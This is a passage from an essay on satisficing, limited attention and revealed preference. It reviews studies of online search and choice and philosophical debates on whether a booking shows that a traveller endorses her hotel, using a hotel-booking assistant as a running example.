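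People's standards can also shift with the offers they happen to see. van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, had 428 people shop online for imaginary products with an announced resale value, and asked them before and during each search how much they were willing to pay. If the lowest price so far was 40 euros above the amount they had stated, they raised that amount by about 14 euros in response. If it was 40 euros below, they lowered it by about 31 euros, although the difference between the upward and downward effects is statistically uncertain. The product was worth the same to them throughout, so their willingness to pay depended partly on the prices they had seen. Someone who saw only expensive offers would have appeared to value the product more.

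An option that is no longer available may still affect what people consider good enough. In *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025) told some participants about a sure payment, then had them search without the option of taking it. These participants found the best option 72% of the time, compared with 69% for people who had never heard of the payment, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they missed the best option, they tended to choose a better-ranked one than the other group did, as we would expect if knowing about the payment had raised their standard.

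### Book shoppers who ignored the price

Evidence from real purchases fits satisficing less well. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (*Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing Behavior*, 2012) used records of Americans' visits to online bookshops in 2002 and 2004. In 76% of purchases, the buyer had visited only one shop in the previous week. Among buyers who had visited more than one, 35% went back to buy from an earlier shop, and nearly half of these had not yet tried every shop they were known to have used before. A shopper who knows how likely each price is and has a fixed reservation price should have bought from the earlier shop on her first visit there, or returned only after trying all the others.

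Going back is weak evidence by itself. A stronger test is whether a high price made people look further. De los Santos and colleagues compared book buyers who visited only Amazon or only Barnes & Noble with those who visited both. The first shop's price was lower or equal for 64% of those who visited one shop and 62% of those who visited both, a difference that could be due to chance. People were also no more likely to keep looking when a shop charged more than usual for a book.

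De los Santos and colleagues conclude that the shoppers behaved more like Stigler's buyers, who decide in advance how many sellers to visit. In an earlier version, *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing Behavior*, they reached the same conclusion after allowing for shoppers who learn about prices as they go. Honka and Chintagunta also found that a fixed plan described US car insurance buyers better than step-by-step search did.

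These results count against the idea that shoppers stop at the first good enough price, but they don't rule out satisficing over shops. Someone who decided years ago that Amazon was good enough might buy there every time without checking the price elsewhere, and her purchases wouldn't respond to that day's price. The researchers also saw prices only for completed purchases and filled in the others from purchases made about 11 days apart on average. Price differences between shops were often small, although the main result held for differences of more than 25%.

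### When tastes are unknown

In the student experiment, a switch from $11 to $8 was clearly a mistake. Mistakes are much harder to identify among book shoppers. About 36% of those who compared shops didn't buy from the cheapest one they had visited. Some may have overlooked the lower price, but others may have paid more for a shop they trusted more or for faster delivery. Similarly, if a traveller saves one hotel and then replaces it with a more expensive one, an observer can't check whether the new hotel is better for the traveller without already knowing what the traveller likes.

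The researchers also set the students' odds, so they knew what those odds were. A traveller who has to guess the odds may stop at the third hotel because it is good, because the first two were discouraging, or because they had planned to read about only three. Each explanation implies something different about how much they would have liked a fourth.

Without a record of the search, researchers often have to assume a stopping rule, and their results can depend heavily on which one they choose. *Returns to Consumer Search* cites Hong and Shum (2006), who used only online prices to estimate the cost of searching for a book. The estimated median cost was $2.32 if shoppers decide in advance how many shops to visit, but $29.40 per search if they decide after each price whether to continue.

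## Which preferences can be recovered from choices and search records?

Suppose a traveller values the three hotels on a list at 90 for the Station Hotel, 80 for the Park Hotel and 40 for the Airport Hotel. She books the first hotel she reads about that is worth at least 70 to her. An observer sees which hotels have rooms on each occasion and which one she books, but doesn't know her utilities, her standard or the order in which she reads.

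This observer can explain any set of bookings as satisficing. If she books the Park on Monday and the Station on Tuesday, all three hotels may be good enough for her, and she may have booked whichever she read about first each day. The same explanation would work if she had booked the Airport. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) prove in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* that satisficing fits every possible set of choices if the order of search can vary freely. The observer then cannot infer her preferences from her bookings.

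Fixing the order creates a different problem. Suppose the site always lists the hotels in the same order, and she always reads from the top. The table shows her bookings for two such orders.

| Hotels with rooms | Order: Park, Station, Airport | Order: Station, Park, Airport |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Park | Station |
| Park and Station | Park | Station |
| Park and Airport | Park | Park |
| Station and Airport | Station | Station |

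The bookings in each column satisfy the weak axiom and look like those of someone who compares every hotel. An observer would conclude from the first column that she prefers the Park to the Station, and from the second the opposite. But her tastes are the same in both columns, and the apparent ranking of these two acceptable hotels reflects only their order on the list. The Airport is her least favourite, but an observer of either column can't be sure of that, because a traveller who found all three hotels good enough would make the same bookings.

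An observer who knows the order of the list can learn more by showing her the same two hotels in both orders. Rubinstein and Salant (2006) analyse such choices in *A model of choice from lists*. If she books the Station both times, she prefers it. If she books whichever hotel comes first, both are good enough. If she books whichever comes last, neither is good enough, because in their version a satisficer who finds nothing good enough takes the last option. Even a complete record of lists and bookings would only show which hotels are good enough and which are not.

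Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean assume instead that a satisficer who finds nothing good enough goes back and takes the best option. The observer can then rank the unacceptable hotels against each other, so her bookings can reveal more about her preferences among unacceptable hotels than among acceptable ones.

### When removing an option changes the choice

To recover more, an observer has to assume something about attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that if a person doesn't notice an option, removing it has no effect on what else she notices. They call a pattern of attention with this property an attention filter. If Γ(S) is the consideration set she forms when the options in S are available, the condition is:

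Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

A traveller who reads only the first three hotels on a list satisfies this condition, because those three stay the same when the twentieth sells out. Someone who doesn't know that an option exists also satisfies it.

Suppose a traveller books x when hotels x, y and z all have rooms, and books z when only x and z do. The classical inference gives a contradiction, since she appears to prefer x to z and z to x. But if she hadn't noticed y on the first occasion, removing it would have left her consideration set unchanged, and she would have booked x again. So she must have noticed y, and because she booked x instead, she prefers x to y.

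We can't tell from these two bookings whether she prefers x or z. Perhaps the first page of results shows only two hotels, and z moves up from the second page when y sells out. In that case she compared x with z and preferred z. Or perhaps she looks only in the district with the most vacancies, and x and y are in one district while z is alone in another. She then looks in the first district until y sells out. After that the districts tie, and she may look in the second and book z, even if she likes it least of the three.

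Several such changes together can correct a misleading record. The supermarket customer described earlier never went beyond the first aisle, so she never bought x while y was in stock, although she preferred x. Masatlioglu and colleagues add two smaller products, z and t, and the store puts y and z in the first aisle. She buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she buys x. When z sells out as well, t takes its place and she buys t. The first change shows that she prefers z to y, and the second that she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y, even though she would never buy x while y is in stock. The economists Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which judges welfare directly from choices without a theory of attention, would rank y above x here.

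This method works only if choices change when an option disappears, and many people's choices are too consistent for that. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2023) applied it to an experiment with ten options and recovered none of the 45 pairwise preferences for 63% of participants.

Freer and Nosratabadi then added the assumption that people notice at least two options before choosing. Suppose someone picks x from x, y and w, and picks y from y and w. She must have noticed both options in the second choice, so she prefers y to w. In the first choice she must have noticed y or w as well as x, so she prefers x to at least one of them. If she prefers x to y, she also prefers x to w, so she prefers x to w in either case. With this assumption, they recovered at least five comparisons for every participant and nine on average, about a third of what full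 consideration would have given. Fewer than 1% of the participants whose choices fitted the original model failed to fit the stricter one.

But a good fit is weak evidence that people compared two options. The traveller in the table would pass this test too, and the observer would wrongly conclude from the first column that she prefers the Park to the Station. Stopping after one look may be common, as it was among the online book buyers described earlier.

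The attention-filter condition is milder, but people can violate it too. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with time to read only three of seven papers. About 39% chose the first three, which fits the condition. Another 19% chose the first, the middle and the last. If papers 2 and 3 are removed, someone with this habit will read paper 5 instead of paper 4, because paper 5 is now in the middle. This violates the condition because removing papers they would not have read changes which papers they read.

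### Using how often people choose each option

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, use the frequency of choices. They assume that a person notices each option with its own fixed probability, whatever else is available, and takes the best one she notices. If she notices nothing, she takes a default, such as leaving the site. The probability that she chooses option a from the set A is then the probability that she notices a and misses everything she likes better:

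p(a, A) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b in A that she prefers to a

Here γ(a) is the probability that a traveller notices option a. Suppose she prefers the Station to the Park but notices the Station only 30% of the time and, independently, the Park 90% of the time. When both are available, she books the Station 30% of the time. She books the Park when she notices it but not the Station, which happens 63% of the time. An observer who only counted bookings would conclude that she prefers the Park.

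The observer can find her real preference by looking at what she books when each hotel is sold out. When the Park is sold out, she books the Station 30% of the time, the same as when both are available. When the Station is sold out, her bookings of the Park rise from 63% to 90%. Only the Station's availability reduces her bookings of the other hotel, so she prefers the Station.

The observer can also work out how often she notices each hotel from how often she books nothing. Suppose she books nothing 7% of the time when choosing between the Station and the Park, 35% between the Station and the Airport, and 5% between the Park and the Airport. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.49, the square of her chance of missing the Station. She therefore misses the Station 70% of the time and notices it 30% of the time. The same method shows that she notices the Airport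 half the time.

The calculation depends on attention staying fixed when the options change. Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge that this assumption is substantial and show that without any such restriction, their model would fit every possible set of choices. The assumption is hard to believe for a list, where removing one hotel moves those below it up the page.

### Shuffling the list

An assistant that controls the display can shuffle the hotels so that each has some chance of being read first. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean show that satisficing is then testable. A satisficer will at least sometimes book any acceptable hotel that has a room, and will never book an unacceptable hotel when an acceptable one is available. With enough bookings from enough different sets of available hotels, the observer can identify which hotels are good enough.

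The observer still can't rank the acceptable options. Suppose the traveller reads about the Station before the Park 3/8 of the time. She books the Station 3/8 of the time and the Park 5/8, although she values the Station more. If the assistant made every order equally likely, each would get half her bookings, whether the Station were worth 71 or 99 to her.

If either the Station or the Park sells out, she always books the other hotel. This means that each hotel's availability reduces bookings at the other, which can't happen in Manzini and Mariotti's model. An observer can reject that model before using it to rank the hotels from what happens when one sells out.

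A satisficer is harder to distinguish from someone who compares everything and is indifferent between the best options. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean point out that if such a person breaks ties at random, her choices will look just like a satisficer's. This ambiguity matters for the assistant because an indifferent traveller would lose nothing by getting the Park every time, while our traveller would lose 10 each time.

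The traveller's standard must also stay the same from one list to another. Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, study satisficers whose standard depends on the options available. The students in the experiment described earlier seemed to set higher standards for longer lists. The assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a hotel good enough on a short list is also good enough on a long one.

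### Recording the search itself

In *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, Caplin and Dean (2008) proposed using a record of provisional choices, like those the student experiment later collected. If a person switches from y to x, she prefers x to y, because she knew about y when she switched.

In that experiment's sets of 40 complex sums, Caplin and colleagues found that only 23% of students' final choices agreed with the true ranking on the classical reading. When they counted only the switches as evidence of preference, about 86% of the provisional-choice data agreed with that ranking.

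Provisional choices, like choices from shuffled lists, can't reveal how a pure satisficer ranks two options that would each have ended her search. She may save the Airport for a moment and then replace it with the Park, which shows that she prefers the Park. But the Park is good enough, so she stops there and never replaces it with the Station. We can still infer that she prefers the option she took to those she passed over, and roughly where her standard lies.

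A log of the pages she opened is more useful for filling gaps in other evidence. In the example with x, y and z, suppose the log shows that she opened both x and z after y sold out. She booked z, so she prefers z to x. Since she also prefers x to y, her full ranking is z, x, y, and she must have overlooked z on the first occasion. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that one extra fact about attention or preference can allow an observer to infer several more.

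People can open a page without taking in what is on it. Dean (2017) makes this point about the online book buyers in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*. On average, they paid $2.60 more than the lowest price at any shop and $1.99 more than the lowest price at the shops they had visited. They could therefore have avoided most of the extra cost by buying from a shop they had already visited. The log can't show whether they missed the lower price or had a reason to pay more.

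Response times can help when someone chooses between the same two options many times and doesn't always choose the same one. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses the finding that people decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. If a traveller picks the Station over the Park in 70 choices out of 100, she may still prefer the Park on average, because she may have liked the Station slightly more on those 70 occasions and the Park far more on the other 30. But if she also chose the Station more often than the Park among choices that took under one second, and the same is true for every other cut-off, then her strong preferences favour the Station too, and the observer can conclude that she prefers it on average.

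With a long list, the time a user takes to choose also depends on how many entries she reads. A satisficer who books after two minutes may have rejected six hotels and then taken the seventh without hesitating. She would have taken it just as quickly whether it was barely good enough or the best in the city.

### Hotels in random order

Websites usually put the hotels they expect people to like near the top, so an observer can't easily tell whether people click on those hotels because of their position or their quality. Ursu (2018) avoided this problem in *The Power of Rankings* by using data from Expedia, which had shown some travellers hotels in random order. Travellers were more likely to open hotels near the top, but once they had opened a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it.

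Position therefore seems to affect which hotels people consider rather than how much they like them. We would expect this from satisficers. A satisficer who opens the eighth hotel has already rejected any she opened above it, so she will book the eighth if it is good enough, just as she would have if it had been first. But we would expect the same from people who open a few hotels and pick the best, so the result doesn't show which rule people follow.

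Ursu also estimated a structural model of search, which specifies people's tastes, their search costs and the rule they follow, then finds the tastes and costs that best explain the recorded clicks and bookings. The rule was Weitzman's. Each traveller's record then gives three kinds of evidence:

- When she opened a hotel, its index was higher than those of the hotels she left for later.
- When she stopped, the best hotel she had found was worth more than the index of any unopened hotel.
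- The hotel she booked was worth more to her than the others she had opened.

Listing hotels in random order makes it possible to separate search costs from tastes. Whether a traveller who has already found a good hotel looks at another depends partly on the cost of searching. Suppose such travellers open a hotel's page when it is randomly placed second but not when it is randomly placed thirtieth. The hotel is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the cost of reaching it.

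A structural model can estimate the utility of a hotel that nobody opened by applying the weights people seem to give to price, stars and location. A satisficer's bookings alone reveal much less, and the extra information comes from assuming that people search optimally. If a traveller stops after three hotels out of habit, the model will probably estimate high search costs. These estimates can depend heavily on the assumed search rule, and for book buyers they differed more than tenfold between two rules.

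### Inferring attention from prices

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, infer attention from how demand responds to prices, without search records. For example, many travellers might usually stay at one hotel that has a single rival. If everyone considers both hotels, and a euro matters equally at either, raising the usual hotel's price by one euro should send as many bookings to the rival as raising the rival's price by one euro sends to the usual hotel.

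Now suppose some travellers rebook their usual hotel without looking at the rival, but a price rise at the usual hotel prompts some of them to look. The usual hotel's price then has an additional effect on the rival's bookings. Say that for every 1,000 travellers, a one-euro rise at the usual hotel gives the rival 5 more bookings, while a one-euro rise at the rival gives the usual hotel only 3 more. The difference of 2 comes from travellers who have started to compare. If the rival initially had 200 bookings, the number of travellers comparing must have grown by about 1%, since 2 is 1% of 200.

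This gives the change in attention, but to find out how many people were comparing in the first place, researchers need to follow the changes over a wide range of prices. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the approach in an experiment where they knew which options people could consider. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl ignored this information and tried to recover it from the choices of about 150 participants.

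### Making options harder to consider

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of their own, with 2,135 people who made 12,297 choices online. Participants chose between lotteries, and the group as a whole faced every possible set of options. Understanding the options required a small mental task, which the researchers set at three levels of difficulty. Participants could also take a default that was worse than the other options but needed almost no effort to consider. The lotteries and the payment rule were the same at every level, so people's tastes had no reason to change with difficulty.

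The researchers first tried the standard random utility model, in which people consider every option but differ in their tastes. The model fit the choices well both when the task was hardest and when it was easiest, but only with a different distribution of tastes for each. An analyst with data from only the hard version would have inferred the wrong preferences from a model that fit well.

They then allowed for limited attention using the logit attention model. This model gives each consideration set a weight, and the probability that a person considers a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all sets that can be formed from the available options. With this model, they could not reject the hypothesis that tastes were the same at all three costs and only attention changed. They estimated that 24% of people chose something worse than their favourite at the highest cost because they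 hadn't considered every option, compared with 17% at the middle cost and 4% at the lowest.

Manzini and Mariotti's simpler assumption, that people notice each option independently of the others, did less well. Even when the researchers allowed for different tastes, they rejected it at the low and middle costs, though not at the highest.

This is good evidence that observers can mistake the effects of effort for differences in taste, but weaker evidence that tastes were stable, because a test can fail to reject a slightly wrong hypothesis. The results also describe the distribution of preferences in a population, so an assistant could not learn from them what any one participant wanted.

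Inferences about preferences also depend on why people take the default. Aguiar and colleagues assume that people take it only when they have considered nothing else, and they use how often this happens to estimate attention. But in de Lara and Dean's experiment, most people who kept the default in large sets had looked at some alternatives first and given up. The model would wrongly classify them as having considered no alternatives. De Lara and Dean's participants also kept the default more often when there were more alternatives, which none of the attention models tested here can explain. Aguiar and colleagues found no such pattern in their own data, so the problem may not have affected their results, but it could well affect an assistant whose users browse for a while and then leave.

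### The assumption behind each method

When choices don't fit a method's predictions, the observer often can't tell which assumption is wrong. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) examines two common assumptions. The first is that the distribution of tastes doesn't depend on which options are available. The second is that adding options never makes people more likely to consider a particular set of options. Either assumption alone is compatible with every possible pattern of choices, so the two can only be tested together. If the test fails, the cause could be changing tastes, unusual attention, or both.

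The table gives the main assumption behind each method and an example of how it could fail for a traveller choosing a hotel.

| Evidence | Main assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that change when an option disappears | Removing an unnoticed option leaves attention unchanged | A banner saying that hotels are selling out makes her hurry and read fewer entries |
| How often she books each hotel | She notices each hotel with a fixed probability, and books nothing only if she notices nothing | She reads every entry and leaves because they are all too expensive |
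| Shuffled lists | Any hotel can be the first she reads, and her standard stays the same | She sorts the list by price before reading it |
| Provisional choices | She always holds the best hotel she has found | She saves an expensive hotel to show a friend |
| Pages opened | She considers the hotels she opens and no others | She rejects a hotel from its photograph in the list without opening it |
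| Response times | She decides faster when her preference is stronger | She answers the door halfway through |
| Structural search models | She follows the search rule in the model | She decides in advance to open three hotels |
| Responses to prices | Uneven responses come from changes in attention | She minds paying an extra euro at the rival less because it includes breakfast |
| Different consideration costs | Extra effort changes her attention but not her tastes | When she is tired from searching, she cares more about a quick check-in |

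## Is accepting an option the same as endorsing it?

The traveller accepted the third hotel by booking it, which a log can record, but the log can't show whether she endorses it. That depends on whether she would still approve of the hotel in situations that may never arise, such as after reading the other 37 entries.

People can accept an option without endorsing it. The traveller might book a hotel at night and regret the booking by breakfast. She might also have endorsed hotel 12, but she never reached it and so couldn't accept it.

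Someone who books a room endorses that choice only if she would still stand behind it after learning the relevant facts as they were when she booked, such as the price, the noise or what else was on offer. If a pipe bursts on her second night, she may be sorry to be there and still stand behind the booking.

### The hotel, the stopping rule and the assistant

When the traveller says she is happy with what she did, she may mean the hotel, the rule she used to stop searching, or her decision to let an assistant search for her.

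Suppose the third hotel is worth 82 to her, and each entry costs her 2 to read. She later learns that the hotel at entry 30 was worth 95. She would swap if it were free, but finding that hotel would have meant reading 27 more entries, at a cost of 54, to gain 13. She can endorse her decision to stop early without believing she got the best hotel.

She could also endorse the hotel but not the rule she used to choose it. If she booked the first hotel on the list out of habit and it happened to be the best of the 40, she may be happy with it and still decide to search more carefully next time.

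Endorsing an option is also different from endorsing the decision to let an assistant search for it. A traveller may love the hotel her assistant found, then learn that the assistant considered only hotels that pay it a commission. She keeps the room but stops using the assistant. Another traveller dislikes her room but would let the assistant choose again, because searching herself would have taken two hours.

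### An argument from acceptance to endorsement

To get from the booking to the conclusion that she endorses the hotel, an observer needs something like these premises:

1. She chose what she preferred among the hotels she considered.
2. She considered the relevant alternatives.
3. Her choice expressed her own standards, not pressure or fatigue.
4. Those standards would survive reflection.

If all four premises are true, they seem sufficient for endorsement. But the booking is direct evidence only for the first, and even that premise has well-known counterexamples.

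### Did she choose what she preferred?

Suppose the traveller books a hotel worth 60 to her instead of one worth 80, because the staff at the better hotel are on strike. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguishes two possible motives. If the strikers' situation upsets her and she would feel bad walking past them, she is acting from sympathy. If she expects to be worse off at the hotel she books but thinks crossing the picket line is wrong, she is acting from commitment. A choice made from commitment doesn't show which hotel would be better for her, though she may endorse it more firmly than any other booking she has made.

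Sen thought economists used a single ranking for too many purposes. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Etc's *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he asks whether one ordering can reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done and also describe what they do. In an earlier paper, from 1973, he accepted that behaviour is a major source of information about preferences but doubted that it is the only one.

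Social rules also make preferences harder to infer from choices. A polite guest may take an apple from a bowl of two but leave the last one. This violates the weak axiom, since the guest chooses an apple over nothing in one case and nothing over the same apple in the other. But it makes sense to anyone who knows the manners involved. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Sen's 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice* describes a guest who would be delighted if the host offered the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it unprompted. Similarly, a traveller sharing a flat with friends might never pick the best bedroom herself but be pleased if an assistant assigned it to her.

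In a 2012 book, Hausman argues for defining preference more broadly, as a total comparative evaluation that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. On this definition, the traveller who respects the strike does prefer the hotel worth 60, because her overall ranking includes the strike. The premise then holds in most cases of deliberate choice, but preference becomes a weaker basis for endorsement because, as Hausman allows, a total ranking may rest partly on whim and no longer hold when the person thinks harder.

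Other economists and philosophers define preference as choice, which makes the premise true by definition. Gul and Pesendorfer defend this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that psychology adds to economics only when it leads to new predictions about choices, which economists can test against the choices people make. They also think economists should study what people choose without acting as their therapists.

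Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a more philosophical defence of defining preference as what someone does or would choose. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and psychologists don't agree on how these work. With this definition, one theory can cover all of these cases without researchers having to settle the psychology. Researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons.

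Thoma also doubts that people have mental attitudes as specific as the preferences in formal models. Someone may want coffee, but it is less plausible that they have an attitude to drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when they aren't running late and there is enough left for their flatmate. Similarly, a traveller may want a quiet room without having judged a particular hotel at a particular price after a delayed train.

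These are good reasons to use choices to predict other choices, and neither defence requires people to endorse what they choose. A pigeon can choose consistently between two keys, but nobody would conclude that it endorses the one it pecks. If preference is choice, the first premise is trivially true, and any argument for endorsement must rest on the other three.

### Did she consider the relevant alternatives?

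A person's choice may not reveal their preference if they misunderstand an option, even one they have looked at. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) imagines Norma choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers and thinks the yellow box contains bananas, which she likes more than apples, so she takes it. If she looked inside again, she would take the red box, because she likes apples more than pears.

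Bernheim calls Norma's ranking of the fruit a direct judgement, because it concerns what she cares about for its own sake. Her ranking of the boxes is an indirect judgement about how to get what she cares about. Bernheim would defer to people's direct judgements, and to their indirect judgements when they are correctly informed. Booking a hotel nearly always involves an indirect judgement, because the traveller wants a good night's sleep and thinks the hotel will provide one.

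Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that even a choice-based theory has to take some account of beliefs when it describes a person's options. If the traveller thought the third hotel was quiet and it turns out to be next to a nightclub, the option she chose was a quiet hotel at that price. She may still endorse that choice after discovering the noise, without endorsing the hotel itself.

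The 37 unread hotels are relevant only if she would prefer one of them once she knew about it. If none is better for her, reading the whole list wouldn't change her judgement, so she can endorse the third hotel after reading only three entries. But she would have been lucky, and nobody could know that without looking at the rest.

### Were the standards her own?

People sometimes choose under pressure from others. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that they would rather riot than not, but they may not want a change of government. They may just think it is dangerous not to join. Similarly, if a traveller books the hotel her manager recommends while the manager is watching, her choice may show only that she would rather not argue.

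Fatigue is harder to deal with, because tiredness is also a legitimate search cost. Suppose the traveller books a hotel worth 62 at eleven at night, although she would have held out for 80 that morning. The observer cannot tell from the booking which of two explanations she would give the next day. She may say that the extra sleep was worth more to her than a better room, in which case her tiredness was one of the costs she weighed, and the lower standard was her own. Or she may say that she was too tired to take in the options and would have booked anything.

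Some of the pressure can come from a person's own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to win. When he takes the drug, he may say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase quoted in course notes from Pomona College. A willing addict has the same craving and also takes the drug, but he identifies with the craving and is content to act on it. Frankfurt also describes a wanton, who has conflicting desires but no preference about which of them wins. A wanton who takes the drug has made no judgement about whether he endorses taking it.

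Sen suggests that people can rank the preference rankings they could have. A traveller who loves flying might wish she preferred trains. An assistant that keeps booking flights would match her current preferences but not the ones she would like to have.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should represent what the person really wants. A traveller might wish she preferred trains only because of what her friends would think of her. That is one reason to ask whether she would still hold her standards after reflecting on them, both those about travel and those about her own desires.

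### Would her standards survive reflection?

Suppose that a week before the trip the traveller would choose a hotel with a gym over one with a bar, but on the evening she arrives she would choose the bar. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) discuss reversals like this in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. One could argue that the earlier choice is the better guide because she made it at a distance from temptation, or that the later choice is better because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and overintellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the pattern of choices can't settle which argument is right.

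"Beyond Revealed Preference" proposes a criterion that doesn't require deciding whether accepting an option means endorsing it. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when the first is available. If a traveller sometimes chooses the gym over the bar and sometimes the bar over the gym, the criterion doesn't rank them. If she always chooses either of them over a hostel, it ranks both above the hostel. The paper shows that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

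A criterion that never overrules a choice will also accept choices based on mistakes, unless the analyst excludes them beforehand. In Bernheim's 2016 paper, the analyst therefore first identifies which choices deserve deference, leaving out those that rest on misunderstandings, and then applies the criterion to the rest. If well-informed choices still conflict, so that someone will sometimes pay at most $3 for an object and at other times up to $5, the analyst concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

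Bernheim also doubts that people have a complete set of preferences for reflection to uncover. Someone may be worried about money, enjoying a glass of wine and bothered by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling of how well life is going. They combine these feelings only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, likewise criticise economists for assuming that each person contains a rational agent whose true preferences are hidden by psychological errors.

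If they are right, the premise can't mean that the traveller's standards match some true preference. But she can still endorse a hotel. A judgement she first forms when someone asks her can survive reflection if she keeps reaching it when she is better informed, less tired or in another mood. If she keeps changing her mind between the gym and the bar, there may be no fact about which she endorses over the other.

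### Turning down something better

The philosopher Michael Slote argued that people can reasonably decline a better option even when taking it has no downside. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), he describes someone who isn't hungry in the middle of the afternoon but would enjoy a snack. A refrigerator beside their desk is full of free snacks, and they aren't dieting, busy, or worried about spoiling their dinner. They don't take one because they feel fine as they are.

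Slote's satisficer differs from Simon's, who stops because searching further is costly or because nobody could work out the best option. A traveller who satisfices in Slote's sense could read about all 40 hotels, see that hotel 12 is better than the third, be able to switch for free, and still keep the third because it is all she needs. She endorses the third hotel with full information, although she doesn't think it is the best.

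Philip Pettit objected that if she judges hotel 12 to be better, she has a reason to take it and no reason to keep the third. One reply is that she cares about not always chasing improvements. But then Hausman would say that overall she prefers to keep the third hotel, so she isn't turning down anything better. The disagreement is partly about the word "better". In either case, she endorses the third hotel, but an observer would be wrong to infer from this that she rates it above hotel 12.

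### Using something more than one wants to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling the bowl could therefore be wrong, and the model shows how a platform that is trying to help its users can make the same mistake.

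In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user sees a stream of items such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. By staying, the user gives up W, the value of doing something else.

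The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and provides no benefit. The expected session length T and the expected value S to the reflective side are therefore:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit, and stays away if S would be negative. The table gives examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

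| Chance of still wanting more (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | no visit | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these platforms have average sessions of 10 items, but a session is worth 10 to the user on one and nothing on the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which it is. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits.

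Moreish content can be good for users. Suppose more moreish items are also better, so that v rises from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. With q at 0.8, the user does best when p is about 0.55, where a session is worth about 6.5 instead of 5. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, when they average over 14 items and are worth nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are what the user actually wants. Bernheim and Rangel would want an argument for that, since a user's reflective side might undervalue harmless fun. The model also assumes that the reflective side correctly predicts how long the user will stay. If so, a decision to visit is good evidence that the user expects the visit to be worthwhile, while a decision to watch one more video may reflect only an impulse. An observer of real users could similarly give more weight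 to choices they make in advance, like subscribing or setting a time limit.

### Is satisfaction a good test?

A study of job seekers suggests that if an assistant asked the traveller afterwards whether she was satisfied, her answer would be hard to interpret.

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students from 11 American colleges and universities through their final-year job search. In November 2001, 548 students answered questions about how much they tended to look for the best option, such as whether they check other radio stations while listening to one they like. The researchers surveyed them again in February and May.

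Students in the upper half of the scale accepted jobs with an average salary of $44,515, compared with $37,085 for those in the lower half. But they rated their satisfaction with the job lower, at 7.0 out of 9 compared with 7.6, and felt worse throughout the search. The gap in satisfaction remained after controlling for salary, grades, subject and university rank.

The students who looked for the best job fantasised more about jobs they weren't pursuing and more often wished they had pursued more options. These two tendencies statistically accounted for their lower satisfaction. So a student may be dissatisfied with a job because she keeps thinking about others, even if she would turn them down.

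The study didn't assign students to a way of searching, so other differences between them could explain the results. The students rated their jobs before starting them, and salary is only one measure of a good job. The scale may also partly explain the results, since *Are maximizers really unhappy* developed a different measure of the tendency to seek the best and found no link with dissatisfaction with life.

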